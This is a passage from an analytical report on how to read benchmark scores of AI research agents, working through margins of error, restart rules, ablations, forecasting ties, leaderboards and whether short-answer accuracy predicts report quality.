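| LiveBrowseComp | 335 | 31.3% | GPT-5.2, 28.0% | +3.3 | −3.6 to 10.2 | Unresolved |
| Seal-0 | 111 | 50.0% | GPT-5.2, 42.3% | +7.7 | −5.4 to 20.8 | Unresolved |

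Seal-0 consists of the hardest questions in SealQA, on which chat models originally scored close to zero. The 7.7-point lead on Seal-0 is more than three times the lead over Gemini on BrowseComp, but it is well within the margin of error because Seal-0 has only 111 questions. The score of 50.0% would mean 55.5 correct answers out of 111, so it is probably an average of several runs.

Pang and colleagues' main table allows 19 comparisons between Glasseeker-9B and commercial models. Glasseeker scored higher in nine and lower in ten, so the claim in the abstract is wrong even on the raw scores. None of the nine leads exceeds its margin, while eight of the ten deficits exceed theirs. The paper's discussion of the table is more accurate, calling the agent "broadly comparable" to commercial models and noting that it trails the strongest ones.

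### Copied scores and restarts

These intervals cover only sampling error. Pang and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B in their own harness but copied the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 from other reports, which used different settings and did not apply the paper's filter against leaked answers.

Copied scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely. For Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, Pang and colleagues give 60.2% and Zhu and colleagues give 66.8%. Glasseeker's 64.0% is between the two. On the October 2025 version of xbench-DeepSearch, the two papers give Gemini 71.6% and 53.0%. The 18.6-point difference is larger than the 13-point margin for 100 questions, so it probably comes from different settings or a copying error.

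Glasseeker's score depends on a retry rule. On BrowseComp, if the agent has not answered after 500 turns, the harness discards the history and restarts the search, up to four times. The agent scored 54.5% without restarts and 61.6% with them. The rule never uses the correct answer, so a user would get the same benefit. But without restarts, Glasseeker would trail Gemini's published score by 4.7 points, with an interval from 0.8 to 8.6.

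Pang and colleagues analyse this effect themselves. Suppose a single start gives the right answer with probability *p* and runs out of turns with probability *e*. With up to *K* starts, the chance of success is

*p* × (1 + *e* + *e*² + … + *e*^(*K* − 1)).

If *p* is 40%, *e* is 20% and *K* is 6, the score rises from 40% to 50%, even though the agent does no better on any single start. If all questions were equally hard, Glasseeker would show its gain if only about 12% of its starts ran out of turns. Pang and colleagues warn that the rule favours agents that often run out, because they get more tries, and recommend comparing agents on a single start or with a fixed total number of turns.

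The restarts also matter for the clearest result in the table, the 9.6-point lead over Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen ran in the same harness and presumably had the same restarts. If it did not, the like-for-like lead is 2.5 points, with a margin of error of 3.9 points.

### Which part of the training helped

Pang and colleagues also ran an ablation, which compares versions of a system with parts added or removed. They first trained the model on examples of successful searches (fine-tuning), then used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from whether its own answers are right. One version added compaction, which summarises a long history during training. The full method also adjusts the weight given to each piece of a search in training, so that a search split into many pieces doesn't count for more than one left whole.

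The table gives the scores and the gains of the full method, with unpaired 95% margins.

| Benchmark | Questions | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning with compaction | Full method | Gain over fine-tuning only | Gain over compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | 59.5% | 55.7% | 64.0% | 4.5 ± 7.9 | 8.3 ± 8.0 |
| Seal-0 | 111 | 34.2% | 42.3% | 50.0% | 15.8 ± 12.8 | 7.7 ± 13.1 |
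| GAIA (text only) | 103 | 63.1% | 65.0% | 75.7% | 12.6 ± 12.5 | 10.7 ± 12.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 100 | 44.0% | 48.0% | 50.0% | 6.0 ± 13.8 | 2.0 ± 13.9 |

The 12.6-point gain on GAIA, from 65 to 78 correct answers out of 103, is borderline, with a confidence interval of 0.2 to 25.1 points. McNemar's test would give a *p*-value below 0.05 if the two versions disagreed on 37 or fewer questions. If they disagreed on 21, the better version would be right on 17 of those and the other on 4, giving a *p*-value of 0.007. The gain is probably real, but confirming it would require the marks for each question.

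That gain also includes whatever any form of reinforcement learning would have added. The last column shows the evidence for the new weighting, where only the gain on BrowseComp-ZH exceeds its margin, and only slightly. Combining the four benchmarks strengthens the evidence. The full method answered about 45 more of the 603 questions correctly than the version with compaction, a gain of 7.5 points with a margin of 5.5. The full method probably produced a better model, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Each version also appears to have been trained only once, so the margin doesn't include variation between training runs.

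The ablation also reports a gain of 6.1 points on BrowseComp over fine-tuning only, but this comparison seems to mix two question sets. Pang and colleagues say they averaged three runs on 200 of the benchmark's questions. The full method's score of 61.6% can't be an average over the 600 answers from those runs, because 369 correct answers would give 61.5% and 370 would give 61.7%. It does match the score on all 1,266 questions. The gain also depends on every version having had the same restarts, since the full method scored 54.5% without them, below the fine-tuned model's 55.5%.

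The ablations by Zhu and colleagues show a similar mix of large and small effects. Letting their agent restart and check its answers raised its score by 17.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH, with a margin of 7.8, and by 15.0 points on 200 BrowseComp questions, with a margin of 8.3. Both gains are clear, though the agent also used more computing. Checking the training questions for a unique answer changed scores on four benchmarks by −0.4 to 2.3 points, all within margins of at least 6.8 points. The check may improve the training data, as Zhu and colleagues conclude, but these changes are too small to establish that.

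### More consistent answers on 20 questions

Zhai and colleagues tried to make a research agent vary less between runs. One change required the agent to write its summaries and reasoning in a fixed structure. Another had it write several sets of search queries at the start and keep only the queries that appeared in every set. They tested each change separately and all of them together, with ten runs on each of 20 DeepSearchQA questions.

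With all the changes, accuracy rose from 24% to 36%, or from about 48 correct attempts out of 200 to 72. Treating the attempts as independent gives this 12-point gain a margin of error of 8.9 points. The gain exceeds that margin, which is already too wide for these 20 questions alone, so the agent did improve on them.

The same margin is too narrow if the result is meant to apply to other questions of this kind, because two questions that went from always wrong to always right would account for 10 of the 12 points gained. The paper doesn't give accuracy for each question, so a better margin requires assumptions. Suppose that 60% of the variance in marks comes from differences between questions, which is close to the figure for the dedicated research agent that Mustahsan and colleagues tested. If the two versions' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across questions, the margin is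 about 12 points and the interval runs from about 0 to 24. With a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −6 to 30.

The gain in accuracy may not extend to new questions. Zhai and colleagues mainly make the more modest claim that the changes reduce variation without making the agent less accurate. The results support this reasonably well, because even the wider interval makes a large drop in accuracy unlikely.

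All five modified versions scored higher than the original agent, but the five comparisons are not independent because they all use the same ten runs of the original agent. If those runs happened to score below the agent's true average, all five measured gains are too large.

The evidence for lower variation is stronger. The chance that two runs gave different answers fell from 0.62 to 0.38. If this measure has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, the margin of error on that 0.24 fall is about 0.19 without pairing, and pairing would probably narrow it. Variation in findings and citations also fell, and the average of the three measures fell from 0.69 to 0.47. This is a fall of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 32% of the starting value, though Zhai and colleagues call it a 22% reduction.

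The experiment can't show which change helped most. Structured reasoning alone lowered the average to 0.62 and structured summaries alone to 0.67, but with 20 questions that difference could easily be due to chance.

Greater consistency also doesn't mean users can trust the answers. With all the changes, two runs agreed 62% of the time, but the agent was right only 36% of the time. Both runs can be right in at most 36% of pairs, so in at least 26% of pairs they gave the same wrong answer.

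### A tie between forecasters and bots

Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a tournament in which people and AI systems, called bots, forecast the same events. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a *p*-value of 0.935.

A two-sided *p*-value of 0.935 means that the 0.26-point gap is 0.082 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.26 / 0.082, or about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −6.0 to 6.5 points. Because the comparison scores the two teams against each other on each question, this interval already reflects the precision gained from pairing.

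A tie like this doesn't show that the teams were equally good, because either the professionals or the bots could be 6 points better. Metaculus scores are logarithmic, so on a yes-or-no question a 6-point lead roughly means giving the actual outcome a probability of 64% instead of 60%, which could matter over many forecasts.

To claim equality, the organisers would have to decide in advance how large a gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole 90% interval falls within that margin in either direction. Here the interval runs from about −5.0 to 5.5 points, which would support a claim that the teams are within 6 points of each other, but not that they are within 2. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.26 points would take more than a thousand times as many questions. The same standard applies to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), which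 covers another forecasting contest. Parity means the gap is small, so the interval must be narrow as well as include zero.

The summer result is much more informative about the change since 2025 than about the change since spring 2026. The bots trailed by 20.0 points in the second quarter of 2025. If that figure had a standard error similar to the summer result's, the change since then is almost 20 points with a margin of error of about 9, so the gap has clearly narrowed. The change since spring 2026, when the bots trailed by 1.25 points, is only 1 point. Its *p*-value of 0.784 implies a margin of about 7, so the bots could have gained or lost several points.

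Selection may have made the bots look better than they are. The team of the ten best did far better than a team of all 274, which trailed the professionals by 12.1 points. Most of the difference between the two bot teams is probably due to skill, but part of it is due to luck if the organisers chose the ten by their results on some of the same questions.

### Regrouping a leaderboard

OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many AI models through one service, publishes leaderboards that include intervals and the number of questions for each score. One leaderboard uses the DeepSearchQA questions by Gupta and colleagues and applies the strict scoring rule. The models can search but read only extracts from the results, so their scores aren't comparable with those of full research agents.

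The table shows the ten highest entries in the snapshot of 20 November 2026. The entries cover different numbers of questions, so the formula for each margin divides *a*(1 − *a*) and *b*(1 − *b*) each by its own entry's *n*.

| Rank | Model | Search provider | Questions | Score | Points behind the leader | Separable from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 745 | 77.0% | – | – |
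| 2 | Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 447 | 76.5% | 0.5 ± 5.0 | No |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 100 | 75.0% | 2.0 ± 9.0 | No |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Parallel | 900 | 73.6% | 3.4 ± 4.2 | No |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Perplexity | 450 | 73.6% | 3.4 ± 5.1 | No |
| 6 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 100 | 73.0% | 4.0 ± 9.2 | No |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 444 | 70.5% | 6.5 ± 5.2 | Yes |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Perplexity | 100 | 69.0% | 8.0 ± 9.6 | No |
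| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Exa | 900 | 69.0% | 8.0 ± 4.3 | Yes |
| 10 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Exa | 100 | 67.0% | 10.0 ± 9.7 | Yes |

Seven of the ten entries could be the best. The eighth and ninth have the same score, but only the ninth is clearly behind the leader, because it was tested on 900 questions instead of 100. After a Bonferroni correction for nine comparisons, it is the only entry still clearly behind. The fourth entry is the most likely to join it if a paired comparison is made on the questions it shares with the leader, since the margin of error would then be about 3 points.

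OpenRouter treats entries with overlapping intervals as unresolved, but says that overlap does not prove they are equal. Under this rule, the seventh entry would be unresolved against the leader, even though the interval for the gap between them excludes zero.

The sixth entry costs $0.10 per question, compared with $3.32 for the leader, and their scores are too close to separate clearly. A buyer could reasonably try the sixth entry first, but its score comes from only 100 questions, so it could be as much as 13 points worse than the leader.

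The scores are higher and the leading group is smaller in OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026). Claude Opus 5 with Perplexity leads with 89.0% on 573 questions. The same model with Parallel is second, 2.7 points behind, which is within the margin of error of 3.5 points. The third entry is 6.6 points behind, which exceeds its margin of 3.9, so the leading group has two members.

The two leaderboards can also be used to compare search providers with the same model. On DeepSearchQA, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.6 points higher with Parallel than with Exa across all 900 questions, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. On BrowseComp, it scored 77.9% with Parallel and 77.8% with Exa. Parallel may be better at finding complete lists, but there is no sign that it is better for research questions in general.

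### How large a gap each benchmark can settle

The verdicts in these examples depend mostly on the size of the gap and the number of questions. The table gives the 95% margin for two agents that each score about 60% with one attempt per question. The paired column applies if the agents disagree on a fifth of the questions.

| Questions | Benchmark of about this size | Unpaired margin | Paired margin |
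|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | xbench-DeepSearch, Seal-0, text-only GAIA | 14 points | 9 points |
| 300 | BrowseComp-ZH, LiveBrowseComp | 8 | 5 |
| 900 | DeepSearchQA | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1,266 | BrowseComp | 4 | 2.5 |

On a benchmark of about 100 questions, two agents' published total scores usually need to differ by at least 14 points to show that one agent is better. Gaps of 5 to 10 points are clear on BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA but often inconclusive on the smaller benchmarks, where comparing the agents' scores question by question could settle them. A 2-point lead in a single run is too small to be conclusive on any of these benchmarks, even with a question-by-question comparison.

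## What a correct answer shows about the research behind it

If a team has sound labels, a good grader, no leaked answers and enough questions for a narrow interval, it knows how often its agent gives the recorded answer to questions of that kind. People who read the score usually want to know instead whether the agent reasons well, would do other research well, or is reliable enough for everyday use.

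### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

An agent looking for Ilse Marn, the invented botanist, might find a woman who described a moss from a volcanic island and give that woman's name without checking the clues about Marn's school and brother. If the woman is Marn, the agent gets full marks. Skipping clues in the same way will produce a wrong answer when several botanists described such mosses.

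In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues measured how often a correct answer comes with faulty reasoning. They chose 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam that require several steps of reasoning and a specific answer, and are not multiple choice. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once, in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. The team judged the final answer and the reasoning separately.

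The answer was wrong in 83 solutions, all of which contained an error. It was correct in the other 154, but 24 of these (16%) also contained an error. Most of these errors had no effect on the answer:

| Where the error was | Solutions |
|---|---|
| In a line of reasoning that the model dropped or repaired | 8 |
| In an extra claim that the answer didn't depend on | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without changing the answer | 7 |
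| In the argument for the answer itself | 2 |

The model was right by luck only in the last two solutions. One question was how many values in a set were below 14. The model wrongly treated two of the values as identical, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Its count was still correct because both are below 14.

Two of the 154 answers were lucky, which is 1.3% (95% interval roughly 0.4% to 5%). On these questions, a correct answer is strong evidence that the main argument works, but weaker evidence that everything in the solution is true.

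The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The two reviews agreed only 79% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled the disagreements, deciding the label for 16 of the 24. The reviewers also had access to the correct answers, which may have led them to miss errors.

Yeadon and colleagues found that knowing the answer affects how models check reasoning. Eight models looked for errors in solutions, with and without the correct answer. When they had it, they caught 30 percentage points more of the solutions with wrong answers, but did no better on the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the correct answer. When the researchers told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the models flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they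 had the true answer. A team that wants a model to check an agent's reasoning should therefore have it do so first without the correct answer.

The physics solutions involved no searching, but Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied research agents in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* They collected 2,790 trajectories on questions from GAIA, xbench and BrowseComp, using three models in two harnesses. Language models flagged possible errors, and human experts checked them. The experts did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent recovered from, but 36.9% of the successful trajectories still contained an error.

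That is more than twice the rate in the physics solutions, partly because the two studies define errors differently. Wang, Feng and colleagues count any claim the agent relies on without support, even if it is true, whereas the physics study counts only false claims. The broader definition suits research agents, because a user may need to cite the evidence. Missing evidence was the most common fault, yet trajectories with this fault failed less often than those with several rarer ones, such as skipped checks. An accuracy score therefore gives developers relatively little reason to fix it.

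### The same score from different evidence

An agent can also get the same score with two set-ups that give it very different evidence. Selvam and Ghosh ran one GPT-5.4 agent on 100 hard SealQA questions with each of three search services, keeping the instructions and the tool for opening pages the same. A second model judged whether each search result or opened page contained enough evidence for the recorded answer.

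| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence in a search result | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Further questions with enough evidence in an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

With Firecrawl, the agent gave 26 correct answers, but the judge found that it had seen a single sufficient document on only 19 questions. At least seven correct answers therefore came without one. The agent may have combined several documents, remembered the answer or guessed. The judge may also have missed some evidence, although it agreed with one author on 94% of the clear cases in a check.

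The study doesn't show that the three services are equally accurate. The 95% interval for the difference between Brave and Firecrawl runs from 10 fewer correct answers to 8 more. Brave's search results also contained about three times as much text as Firecrawl's, so its advantage in evidence may come from quantity rather than better ranking.

Ten questions were answered correctly with all three services, and 44 with at least one. Selvam and Ghosh suggest testing whether an agent could choose the best service for each question, but they ran each service only once. On average, any two services gave different results on about 23 questions. In Mustahsan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's marks differed between two attempts on 18% to 19% of questions, even though the service stayed the same. Those were different questions, but the comparison suggests that much of the apparent difference between services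 could be due to chance.

### From hidden facts to open questions

Questions written backwards from a short answer, such as those that *OpenResearcher* (2026) describes in BrowseComp-ZH, help an agent in ways that ordinary research doesn't. The agent can assume that exactly one answer exists, and it can stop when it finds something that fits all the clues.

Now suppose someone asks why so few women of Marn's generation led botanical expeditions. The agent has to decide which countries and years to cover, and check whether the number really was low. The question contains no clues it can use to judge when it has read enough. If it misses an important archive, its report may still look complete.

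The typical failures also differ between the two kinds of task, and Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list them in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. When searching for a fact, agents ignore evidence they have already retrieved, rely on short extracts without opening the page, or stop too early. When writing reports, they overlook conflicts between sources, fill gaps with unsupported claims, or stray from the request. The study used different agents for each kind of task, so it can't show whether an agent that is good at one is also good at the other.

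Other researchers also treat finding facts and writing reports as separate skills. *QUEST* (2026) tests fact finding, report writing and citation as three capabilities, and *DEER* (2025) describes search benchmarks as "one step removed" from report quality. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) notes that developers had tested most research agents on question answering. In its analysis of about 1,000 reports, agents understood their tasks but struggled to combine and verify evidence.

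### What expert grading adds and what it costs

*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* describes a broader test. Experts wrote 70 management consulting tasks, each with two to four files that contain realistic mistakes, such as a footnote that contradicts the main text. Each response is graded on about 15 yes-or-no checks, and an expert also rates it from 0 to 3 on five criteria, including accurate data, sound analysis and usable format. To be acceptable, a response must pass at least 80% of the checks and average at least 2.5 on the criteria, with no zeros.

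OpenAI's o3 deep research agent produced acceptable work on 11 of the 70 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 9 each. The earlier figure of 21.4% for Gemini equals 9 of 42 responses, so it probably comes from a smaller round of grading. The experts also found faults that a short-answer test would miss. For example, in a task about reassigning delivery riders in India, Claude cited real web pages, but they were about reading data files in a programming language.

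One expert graded each response and a second reviewed those grades instead of grading the response separately, so the study can't show how often two experts would agree. The gap between models also depends on how the grades are combined. On a scale from 0 to 100, o3 led Claude by 22.9 points under a rule that gives a response zero overall if it scores zero on any criterion, and by 11.3 points without that rule.

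Even checking individual claims in a report is hard. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims from AI-written reports on questions in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

Four fifths of the hidden claims were unsupported, and most of those were true statements that the team had altered to introduce an error. Given the overall figure, the specialists must have judged between 51% and 76% of the unsupported claims correctly, depending on how they did on the rest. Their accuracy could be quite different on an ordinary report, which would have fewer false claims.

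Huang and colleagues then had AI agents challenge the specialists' labels and supply evidence, while the specialists decided each dispute. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. This is a large improvement, but mistakes that the specialist and the agents share go unnoticed, as with other labels corrected after models disagree with them. Scores from different versions of the labels also aren't directly comparable.

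Rubrics can replace a single label with many smaller ones. *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 100 tasks based on real user requests, with an average of 39 criteria per task. About half of the criteria concern factual accuracy, and the rest cover depth of analysis, presentation and citations. Perplexity's own agent came first with 70.5%. The paper reports a margin of ±0.3 points, but this covers only repeated grading of the same reports. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the choice of 100 tasks adds a standard error of 2 points.

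Graders may also reward length. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which compares ten agents, reports twice as long scored about 6 points higher with one model as judge and about 4 points higher with another, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. Longer reports may contain more useful material, so this doesn't prove that length itself earned the points. The ranking of agents can also depend on which quality is scored. MiroThinker's developers report in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) that their agent wrote the best reports in a test on 50 queries, but ChatGPT's research agent scored highest on factual accuracy.

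### Whether short-answer scores predict report quality

No published study appears to correlate agents' scores on short-answer benchmarks with the quality of their reports or with results for their users. The closest studies compare other measures. *LifeSearch* (2026) compares agents' report scores with how many steps they took and how much they wrote. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares experts' ranking of six systems with a benchmark's automatic ranking.

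A rank correlation is 1 if two measures put the systems in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The third correlation and all the intervals were calculated for this report from the published figures.

| Measures compared | Systems | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report score and number of steps (*LifeSearch*) | 12 | 0.76 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Report score and report length (*LifeSearch*) | 12 | 0.60 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
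| Experts' ranking and automatic ranking (*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*) | 6 | 0.60 | −0.4 to 0.9 |

With so few systems, even a correlation of 0.60 could be due to chance. The automatic ranking put Elicit, a research assistant, second, while the experts put it fifth.

In the consulting benchmark, the share of yes-or-no checks that a response passed correlated at 0.80 with the expert's average rating, across 210 responses from only three agents. This suggests that many small factual checks can capture much of what experts value in a report. It doesn't show that an agent good at finding one hidden fact will write good reports, because both measures describe the same response.

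Some easily measured qualities of a literature survey predict little about its academic value. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), no measure of surface quality had a correlation above 0.40 with academic value across 40 AI-written surveys.

A direct study would give the same agents both kinds of test. If the correlation between the two scores were 0.8, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.4 to 0.9 with 12 agents and about 0.6 to 0.9 with 30. The agents should also be similar in overall ability. If the study mixes very weak and very strong agents, the strong ones will probably do better on both tests, and the resulting high correlation won't help a buyer choose between two leading agents.

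### The case for short answers

Given these problems with grading reports, the cheap and consistent grading of short answers is a real advantage. Short answers are also hard to bluff when there are many possible answers. Let *s* be the share of attempts in which the agent does sound research, and suppose these always give the recorded answer. Let *g* be the chance that unsound research gives it too. The share of correct answers that come from sound research is

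*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *g*).

If *s* is 60%, this share is only 75% for yes-or-no questions, where *g* is 50%. It rises to 99% if *g* is 2%. In the physics study, 85 solutions either had a wrong answer or reached the right one through an invalid argument, and 2 of them (about 2%) had the right answer. For research agents *g* is probably higher, because they can remember answers or recognise a likely candidate from a few clues.

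Finding a hidden fact is also part of research. *DRACO* includes "Needle in a Haystack" among its ten task categories and acknowledges that tests with fixed answers measure important research skills. In one of the consulting tasks, a single wrong revenue figure would lead a packaging company to commit about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis. An agent that often gets such figures wrong can't be trusted with the report, however well it writes. A low short-answer score is therefore a good reason to doubt an agent's reports, but a high score doesn't show how well the agent would choose, combine and explain its evidence.

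### Average accuracy and dependable use

An agent with high average accuracy can still be unreliable, even on questions exactly like those in the test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four close variants. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly across repeated attempts. This extends pass^*k* from repeated attempts at one question to close variants of it.

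The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed an average of only 85.8% of question families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). They could solve at least part of every family, so the failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could do at least once and what it did every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

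The results also suggest that the mistakes cluster. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on every attempt, and passing a family requires four correct answers to each of its four variants, it would pass 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families. The best models did much better than that, so most of their mistakes must fall in a minority of families. A user may therefore see almost no errors or the same failure repeatedly, depending on how often their work involves those tasks.

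These figures overstate how often models fail at everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four attempts. The test also provides little evidence about how well models search, since they answered in a single turn without tools and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. A research agent that works mainly with text would avoid many of those errors, but it could make others during a long search.

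How much a failure matters also depends on its consequences, but accuracy counts every wrong answer equally. *DRACO* gives at most 20 points for meeting a criterion but deducts up to 500 for a dangerous medical recommendation. An agent that gets doses wrong could be much riskier to rely on than one that gets minor dates wrong, even if their accuracy is the same.
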